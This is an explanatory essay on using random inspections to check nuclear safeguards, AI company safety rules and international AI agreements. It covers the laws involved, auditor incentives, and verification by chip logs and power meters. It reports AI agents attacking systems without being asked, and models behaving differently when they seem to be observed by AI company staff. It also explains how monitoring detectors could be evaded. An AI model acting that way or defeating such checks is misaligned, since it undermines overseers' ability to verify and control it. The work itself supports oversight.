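The IAEA's standard agreement lets it ask for a *special inspection* when routine ones don't give it enough information. It made its best-known request to North Korea in February 1993. North Korea had said it separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the IAEA's samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made.

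North Korea refused the inspection, saying that the sites were military. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

Unlike Iraq's refusal, this one was good evidence of what the country was hiding, and it did have consequences. After a crisis in which the United States considered bombing the reactor, the two countries made a deal in 1994 that froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. But the deal also promised North Korea fuel oil and two new reactors, and it postponed the inspection of the two sites. That inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

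### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows what happens when a state refuses even routine inspections. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month.

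Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, but later let inspectors into some facilities, though none of the sites that had been attacked. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The 13th was a power plant in early construction.

Inspections stopped after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They visited in early June (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026) and again in September. The IAEA had no access to any declared nuclear facility between those visits, as Farrey told the board on behalf of four Western governments (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

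The main concern is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material every month. By November 2026 it had been unable to do so for about a year and a half, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. Before the February attacks, they showed the IAEA regular traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels because the images couldn't show what was inside. It knows even less about the new enrichment plant that Iran has declared. In November it still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment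 plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens to attack again. It has also asked the IAEA to protect its information after the United States offered up to $20 million for details of the nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blames the victim, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The IAEA replies that Iran can't make its legal obligations conditional on an end to threats, and that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out.

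Iran's fear is reasonable, because an inspection report that gave the location of surviving uranium could help an attacker. But this fear doesn't explain everything, because Iran stopped implementing the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, in February 2021, four years before the attacks. It had also failed for years to explain uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites.

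### What a refusal reveals

Refusing an inspection is evidence of a violation only to the extent that violators refuse more often than innocent states. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state is hiding something, and that it would refuse 90% of the time if it were. If innocent states refuse 20% of the time, a refusal raises that chance to 66%. If the threat of bombing makes innocent states refuse 70% of the time, a refusal raises it to only 36%. Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence that it is hiding something than the same refusal would be in peacetime, although the missing uranium is dangerous either way.

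A state that can refuse inspections is also harder to deter. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a fine of 90, an audit probability above 10% was enough. Now suppose the state can turn inspectors away, losing 30 but keeping the gain. It will then refuse every time, and deterring it requires an audit probability above 33%. If it would lose less than 10 by refusing, no audit probability is high enough to deter it.

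American transport workers who refuse a drug test face the same consequences as those who fail one. Treaties rarely achieve the same for states that refuse inspections, because the penalty depends on what other states decide at the time. The IAEA's board found Iran in violation in June 2025 but put off reporting it to the Security Council for more than a year. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says that this patience did not improve Iran's cooperation.

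The board finally voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. New penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met in October, when the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, again asked for access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites.

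States can agree on penalties in advance to get around a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Iran rejected them as invalid and still didn't open the bombed sites to inspectors. By then it had been under heavy American sanctions for years, so the UN sanctions may have added too little to change its decision.

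Acting on a refusal can also end any remaining cooperation. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information. Military action has reduced inspectors' access even more. After the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, the country had no UN weapons inspectors for four years, and the attacks on Iran have left the IAEA unable to say where Iran's most dangerous uranium is.

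## Could random inspections check whether AI companies follow safety rules?

Iran can turn inspectors away because nobody can easily force it to let them in. A government has more power over an AI company because it can make access a condition of doing business. Governments have made little use of this power so far. The new American laws on AI safety rely mostly on what companies publish about themselves, and none provides for unannounced inspections.

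### What the laws and pledges require

The state laws cover *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to the handful of developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the AI companies it covers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require audits or grant any power to inspect. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

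The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require audits either. It lets an office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad. But the act's examples all concern reporting and publication, so it is unclear whether the office could order inspections.

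Illinois is the first state to mandate independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, while the state gets a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

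The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can do this only when a company's documents leave questions unanswered or to investigate serious risks, and it must send the company a request with reasons and a deadline. EU product law allows unannounced visits to check AI systems sold as products, but not to check whether companies meet their safety duties for the underlying models.

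The other commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

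Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more ambitious pledge that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators, who would work inside the company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) says they would have desks, badges and the right to publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. By November the company had begun working with such evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making them part of federal law.

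| | Who picks the auditor | When checks happen | Unannounced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No audit | – | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit | – | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | Once a year from 2028 | Not required |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | When it has questions or suspects a serious risk | No, the company gets a deadline |
| White House accord | The company | No date for finishing | No commitment |
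| Anthropic's pledge | The company | Continuously | Possible, since evaluators are already inside |

A company can also abandon a voluntary pledge. Ough writes that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

### What to leave to chance

Tax offices audit at random because they can't audit everyone. A regulator with only a handful of AI companies can inspect all of them every year, so choosing companies at random would just leave some unchecked. Random selection is more useful for deciding when inspectors visit each company and which training runs, logs and employees they examine.

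Surprise matters most for safeguards that a company can switch on and off. Suppose a company has promised to monitor everything its AI agents do on its own computers, but the monitoring slows engineers down. The company could turn it on for the annual audit in March and off again in April. A regulator could instead hold a daily lottery with a 2% chance of a visit, or about five visits in a year of 250 working days. A four-week lapse would then have a 33% chance of overlapping with a visit, and a four-month lapse an 81% chance. The daily chance would stay at 2% even just after a visit, so the company could not safely relax then, the way nursing homes do.

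Other violations leave lasting evidence. If a company promised to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, the results should still be there months later, and knowing the audit date helps the company only if it can invent them afterwards. The mailbox that nuclear inspectors use could prevent companies from inventing results. Each day, the company would send the auditor a *hash* of every new record of a training run or safety test. A hash is a short code that doesn't reveal a record's contents but no longer matches if anyone changes them. The auditor could later check randomly chosen records against their hashes.

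Auditors should examine all of the largest runs and a random sample of the others. Suppose a company has 400 smaller runs and the auditors have time to check 20. If the company broke its rules in ten of the 400, the auditors have about a 40% chance of picking at least one of those ten. If it broke them in only one, the chance is 5%. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting repeated violations than a single one, however serious.

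Inspectors can also choose whom to interview at random. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. If 12 of a company's 1,000 technical staff know about a violation, 30 random interviews have a 31% chance of including at least one of them. That person may still say nothing, but random selection gives them some cover if they do talk, because the company can't tell which of the 30 informed the inspectors.

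### Who could report on AI companies

Sampling from a company's list won't reveal a training run the company left off. Third-party reporting could help, because a run above the legal threshold needs a huge number of chips. Roughly, 10^26 operations would take 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, about three months. A cloud provider knows when a customer rents that many chips, and a chip seller knows who has bought them. A regulator could compare their reports with the company's list, but none of the three state laws requires such reports.

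These reports would reveal less than an employer's report of a wage. A cloud provider can usually see how much computing a customer used, but not whether the customer ran its safety tests. The developer could also claim that it used the chips to answer users' questions instead of training a new model, much as firms in Ecuador reported higher costs when the tax authority found their hidden sales. Some of the third parties also aren't independent. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in AI developers.

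Employees know much more, and insiders exposed most of the biggest doping scandals. California and Illinois forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that a test never happened may have to rely on general whistleblower laws. California's lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

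### How a company could get around the rules

Companies must publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model to outsiders. If they use a model only internally, they send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months, though California lets a company set another reasonable schedule. An evader could therefore keep its riskiest model in-house and face much less scrutiny. This would be a serious gap because companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down.

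A company might also stay under the computing threshold. The laws count later training of the same model, so splitting one long run into several shorter ones doesn't help. But a company could train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model might not count as a frontier model even if it had many of the same abilities.

New York's act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. A company could avoid it by developing a model elsewhere and not deploying or operating it in New York.

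The easiest way for a developer to avoid a violation may be to promise less. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, but the developer writes the plan and can change it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It could replace a promise to test every model monthly with one to test "as appropriate", which would be too vague for surprise inspections to enforce.

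Inspectors could reduce some of these problems by sampling from all of a company's large computing jobs, including internal ones, instead of from the models it has declared. They would need legal authority to do this and minimum standards to check the jobs against.

### Are the fines large enough?

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue skips a safety test and releases a model a week early. If the new model raises its revenue by 10%, the extra week is worth about $19 million. The table shows how likely the company must be to get caught for the deterrence condition to hold, assuming it gets the maximum fine and loses the $19 million.

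| Maximum fine | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in any of the three states) | 95% |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | 86% |
| $10 million (first violation in New York's original bill) | 66% |
| $30 million (later violations in New York's original bill) | 39% |
| $300 million (3% of revenue, under the EU's AI Act) | 6% |

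The original New York figures come from IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. California made a similar cut, from $10 million to $1 million, before passing its law.

The state fines look even weaker if the company keeps the extra revenue, and no state law requires it to give that money back. It would then gain at least $16 million even if an inspector caught it every time. The EU fine would still deter the company at a 6% chance of getting caught. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, which would remove the reason for releasing it early.

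These numbers come from an invented example, and a company has more to lose than the fine. Customers may leave, injured people may sue, and employees may quit. One release could also involve several violations, each with its own fine. But the possible gains are very large. Karpf (2026) mentions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has boasted of a possible $30 trillion market. That is the size of the whole market, not Anthropic's expected revenue, but even a millionth of it is $30 million. Gujarat's regulator found that extra inspections achieve little when ordinary violations go unpunished, and American states could find the same with AI companies.

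### Who should choose the auditor?

Both Illinois and the White House accord let the company choose its auditor. Another experiment in Gujarat shows why this is risky (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Gujarat required certain plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system for two years.

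1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they didn't depend on the plant for their money.
3. Other engineers went back to a random sample of the plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

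Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the old system's false reports came largely from its incentives rather than from a few dishonest auditors. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

Illinois has adopted only part of this. It bans fees that depend on the results, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The state could instead assign auditors at random, collect the fees itself, and pay a second team to repeat a randomly chosen part of each audit.

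One argument for letting companies choose their own auditors is that they know which ones understand their systems and can keep secrets. Another is that a large auditing firm has a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But Enron had chosen and paid Andersen, and the risk of collapse didn't prevent the failure.

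A bigger difficulty is that experts may honestly disagree about whether an AI model is safe enough to release, whereas two engineers who measure smoke from the same chimney should get similar readings. Repeat checks would work best for factual questions, such as whether a test took place or whether monitoring was on on a given day. The evidence from Gujarat is good enough to justify assigning auditors independently for at least these parts of an audit.

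### Sampling what models do in ordinary use

Sometimes the problem is a model's own behaviour. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A company can follow its testing plan honestly and still miss such a danger if its models behave differently during tests.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that the models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

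Chiodo concludes that auditors can't rely on test environments alone and must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by random sampling of real interactions, because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

Random sampling can reveal common problems, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of a million, a sample of 3,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of including a case. Sampling also can't show what a model would do with abilities or tools it doesn't have yet. To test for rare or future dangers, researchers have to set up difficult situations on purpose, as Steinhardt's objection implies.

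But sampling can show whether those tests are believable. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in tests, but only 90% of similar requests in a random sample of ordinary use. Auditors would then know not to rely on the test results, much as mystery shoppers in Chile revealed what inspectors couldn't see. Auditors should pick the conversations after they have taken place, so that the model has no sign of an inspection to detect. They could sample logs of AI agents' work inside the company in the same way, which would avoid reading the public's private conversations.

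### Secrecy, capture and scarce experts

Companies have good reason to limit inspectors' access. Someone who stole a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, could run the model without its safeguards, and a stranger demanding immediate entry might be trying to steal them. Illinois therefore lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on the premises, a form of managed access.

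Companies can also use secrecy to hide bad news. Anthropic keeps the right to redact sensitive information from its evaluators' reports, though Amodei says it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks even reserving this right concedes too much. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects political and commercial interests to influence redactions. To discourage unjustified redactions, an official with security clearance could read a random sample of the redacted passages and fine the company for any it had no good reason to remove. The company could still keep its real secrets out of the reports.

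Embedded evaluators have a big advantage for surprise checks because they are already in the building. They could pick a training run at random each morning and ask for its records. But they may become too friendly with the people they are checking. Chiodo imagines them going to staff drinks on Fridays and finding it hard to criticise their friends, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside employees. But those supervisors answer to a regulator, while Anthropic invites its own evaluators and could presumably stop inviting them.

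Rotating the evaluators every year or so would make close friendships less likely, although each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. Repeat checks by outsiders could do more, because an evaluator who ignores a missing test to spare a colleague would risk being caught if a second team might examine the same run.

A second team would also need experts, who are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, since nobody else can judge that part of the work. Random sampling saves time, but checking 20 runs takes the same range of skills as checking 400. Ziosi (2026) likewise concludes in *Trust but Verify* that California must strengthen its network of evaluators. The state has passed laws to develop standards for auditors and register them, and Virginia is studying how to license them, according to the Transparency Coalition.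 Registration could keep out incompetent auditors, but it could also worsen the shortage at first.

Random assignment can start before the shortage of qualified auditors ends. If only three firms are qualified and one of them is lenient, a company that chooses its own auditor can hire the lenient one every year. With a lottery, the company would have a one in three chance of getting that firm each year and a 4% chance of getting it three years in a row.

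## Could random inspections verify an international agreement on AI?

Under an international agreement on AI, each side would have to let foreign or neutral inspectors into some of its most secret buildings. No such agreement exists yet, but researchers have worked out how inspectors might check compliance with one, and engineers tested some of the equipment in 2026.

### What an agreement might limit

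An agreement could limit large training runs, large clusters of AI chips, or the use of models without safeguards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a strict version, in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts dangerous research and the scale of training. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a milder one. Each country would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. This would give the other side warning without stopping or slowing the run.

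Large clusters are the easiest of these to check because they need big buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, which nobody can move overnight.

Training runs are harder to check because the same chips can switch between training a model and answering users' questions within a day. A run produces a distinctive pattern of power use while it lasts, and it leaves behind the model's weights and any records the developer kept.

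Missing safeguards leave less visible evidence than other violations. From outside, a data centre running a model that passed its safety tests looks the same as one running a model that didn't, and the operator can quickly swap one model for the other. Inspectors would need a way to confirm which model is running.

### Chips that keep a log

The best-known scheme for checking training runs comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

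1. Authorities track AI chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know who owns them.
2. From time to time, each chip logs a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
3. The developer keeps a record of every training run, detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of it.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs. The owner may have to send the chips to a neutral site for this.
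5. The developer must produce a training record that accounts for each snapshot. Inspectors check that the record really leads to those weights, and that the run kept to the rules.

A developer that carried out a banned run would be left with snapshots it couldn't explain. The logs last, so inspectors could find them months after the run ended.

In one of Shavit's examples, a developer has 100,000 chips and the banned run takes 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Inspectors need to check about 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. This small sample is enough because the run would occupy at least 4% of the chips. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so the run would need at least 4,000 of them for the whole year. The sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use shows that 57 random checks have a 90% chance of including at least one of those chips.

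Finishing faster would make the developer easier to catch. To complete the run in a month, it would need about 49,000 chips, and four checks would have a 93% chance of finding one of them. If the developer owned a million chips, though, the slower run would use only 0.4% of them, and inspectors would need about 575 checks. Shavit roughly estimates that the scheme would need 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has.

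The scheme has several weak points. Older chips don't keep logs, several owners could secretly split a run, and anyone with a copy of the weights can use the model on unmonitored chips. A developer could also invent a record of a harmless run that seems to produce the same weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud look for efficient ways to check whether the claimed data produced the model.

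### Inspecting the building instead

Current AI chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined government from tampering with them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Servers around the world could roughly locate a future chip by timing its replies to their signals, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the replies from somewhere else. Inspectors could instead visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, and they could start immediately.

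Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing how they are used. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and inspectors confirm enough of it to rule out a large secret run. For example, a data centre with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 66 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did 70% of the time, only about 53 million chip-hours are unexplained, which is too few for a run of that size.

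But two such data centres would together have 105 million unexplained hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across all of a country's data centres, perhaps including fairly small ones.

Another of their ideas is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions in text does. A data centre could have groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but only slow ones to the outside. To train a large model efficiently, the operator would have to rewire the building, much as the operator of an enrichment plant would have to change its pipes. Random visits are much better at catching changes to wiring than changes to software. The limit will work less well if developers learn to train models with less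 communication between chips.

### Choosing chips that neither side can predict

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would first agree on safety standards and monitor chips remotely. Later, its inspectors could visit the largest data centres and open randomly chosen racks to see if anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. They wouldn't need to look at any models, which should make the visits easier to accept.

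The agency could also check randomly chosen chips against a register. If 5% of the chips listed at a site have gone elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 60 chips from the list have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Each chip needs an identity number that is hard to forge, or the operator could pass off chips borrowed from another site as the missing ones.

Both sides also have to trust that the selection is random. If the host country picks the chips, it can avoid the ones it has tampered with, and if the inspectors pick them, the host may suspect them of going after particular secrets. Instead, each side can choose a secret number and give the other a hash of it. Once they have exchanged hashes, they reveal the numbers and add them. If one side chose 7,213 and the other 4,480, the total is 11,693, and inspectors open the rack with that number. Neither side can steer the result,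 because the hashes prevent them from changing their numbers after seeing the other's. A side that refuses to reveal its number would have to count as refusing the inspection.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of coin toss in a design for monitoring data centres. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would record hashes of all the data that passes. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. Like the mailbox at nuclear plants, this commits the operator to its records in advance. The devices can't detect a hard drive that someone carries out, so the site would still need guards or cameras.

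### Six layers of verification

Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. No single method is reliable enough to support an agreement between rivals, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining six.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
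|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Detailed logs of what each chip did | Someone may have tampered with the chips, even at the factory |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, to check that the declared jobs add up | Inspectors probably need a separate trusted cluster to repeat some of the jobs |
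| Whistleblower programmes | Tips about any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the other side didn't agree to provide | Hard for other countries to verify |

Combining the layers helps because they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 50% chance of missing a violation and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is only 12.5%. But some layers can fail together. For example, a government that staffed a secret project with loyal officers would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

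Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have done much more work on them. Physical visits would help in the meantime and stay useful later, since someone has to check that a meter is still attached to the right cable.

### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

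Belfield compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both need huge, expensive facilities and equipment that few companies can make. Each type of equipment that the main nuclear export group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips may therefore be easier to track than enrichment equipment.

The comparison no longer holds once a model exists. Careful measurement can reveal that an operator has taken 75 kg of uranium-235 out of a plant, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Uranium and chemical weapons also leave particles on walls and in drains, while a chip with no protected log may keep no trace of last week's work.

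AI violations can also be much faster. If 30,000 H100s need about three months to do 10^26 operations, 300,000 could do them in nine days. Inspectors who came on random days, once a month on average, would have a 95% chance of visiting during the three-month run but only a 26% chance of visiting during the nine-day one. Even if they arrived during a run, the operator could switch the chips to permitted work while they were still at the gate. To catch fast runs, inspectors need something that keeps recording between visits, such as chip logs or power meters.

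Late detection is also a bigger problem for AI than for tax. The deterrence condition assumes that a violator who gets caught loses the gain, but other countries can't easily take away a model that a state has already trained. If the model gives that state a lasting military advantage, it might accept any penalty the others could impose. Inspectors would then have to find the training run early enough for other countries to respond before it finished.

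### Secret data centres

Unmonitored chips undermine almost any limit on AI. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this is true even of rules that don't mention computing. For example, a company required to wait before using a new model internally could evade the rule by running the model on chips that nobody is watching. Lifland wants AI companies to start by reporting how they divide their computing between research, safety work and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures.

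Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is a more reliable way to detect secret data centres than searching for buildings, because a covert site may be hard to spot and a developer could split the chips among several sites. Inspectors would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with their own chip counts. Satellite images and electricity use could provide further clues.

Inspectors would need a very accurate count of AI chips. Suppose factories have made 10 million H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 1% is 100,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than a month. Some of those chips will have broken down or been scrapped, so a gap in the count wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when measurement error makes uranium appear to be missing.

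If a tip pointed to a particular warehouse, a challenge inspection could check it. The chemical weapons rules can keep inspectors waiting outside for days, but that delay would matter less here. An operator could erase the chips in that time, but removing 100,000 of them along with their cooling and power equipment would be difficult, and the trucks would be easy to see. An agreement could therefore make an undeclared cluster a violation in itself, whatever it had been used for, so that inspectors would only have to prove that the chips were there.

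Governments might be more willing to request inspections if they had a yearly quota they could use without making an accusation, as under New START, and if they could use it for suspicious sites as well as declared ones.

### Keeping the weights secret

Most proposals rely on managed access, because a country that let inspectors copy its best model would be giving it away. Inspectors could repeat part of a training run in a small data centre that both sides guard, and take away only the result of the check. They could also compare hashes, without seeing the weights, to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed its tests.

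Daley doubts that this fully solves the problem, because each measure that reassures one side can reveal something about the other. A power reading detailed enough to identify training might also show how efficiently a rival trains its models. As AI gets better at analysing such data, inspectors will detect more cheating but also learn more secrets, which gives the host a reason to allow them less access. Daley warns that opponents at home can then use the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

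AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes the opposite view and proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to buildings, internal messages, code and computing records. This would need no new technology and could enforce detailed rules that counting chips can't, such as limits on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. The article argues that these companies already lose so many secrets to spies that letting inspectors in would expose little more.

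That argument is more convincing for research ideas, which employees carry from job to job, than for weights, which companies can guard more closely. The proposal also relies heavily on the companies' own records. An AI company hiding something from its government would have to deceive inspectors without help, but under an international agreement the government might help it, as Russia's did when its anti-doping laboratory reported false results. Randomly chosen interviews and independent power meters would make false records harder to maintain.

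### What the 2026 tests found

Power meters are attractive because inspectors can attach them outside the chip, where the operator's software can't alter the readings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Software learned the current's normal pattern during permitted work and raised an alarm at anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

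In earlier tests that Kimpson summarises, software trained on examples of cheating recognised ordinary training with 97% or 98% accuracy but did much worse against some disguises that weren't among its examples. Kimpson's detector has the advantage of not needing examples of a disguise in advance. But it does need an uncorrupted recording of permitted work, and an operator who tampers with that recording can make the detector miss training without any sign of failure.

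The test involved one chip and a small model, and the operator didn't adapt its methods to the detector, as a strategic evader would. False alarms could also be a serious problem. The detector raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, probes on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips or investigate a random sample of the alarms.

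A single meter for the whole building would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated data. Training repeats the same cycle about once a second, and a meter that took two readings a second could detect at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide. The most effective way to hide a run needed roughly two to four times as much computing, and a full day of monitoring still caught most runs hidden this way. Like good tax audits, such monitoring would leave some evasion possible but make it expensive. But other computing tasks with a similar cycle also set off the detector, and nobody has yet repeated the test in a real data centre.

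Larger trials are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's own pilot system for repeating parts of a computation on a rack of H200s. It also describes a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results even when they are bad. Such a test is much more informative than a demonstration in which nobody tries to cheat. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the idea succeeding.

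### Could it work soon?

Scher and Thiergart think that, with enough political will, countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon. They also say that most of the methods they describe need years of further research. Both can be true because inspectors, cameras and strict limits can replace some of the missing technology, although countries would have to give up more secrecy and computing.

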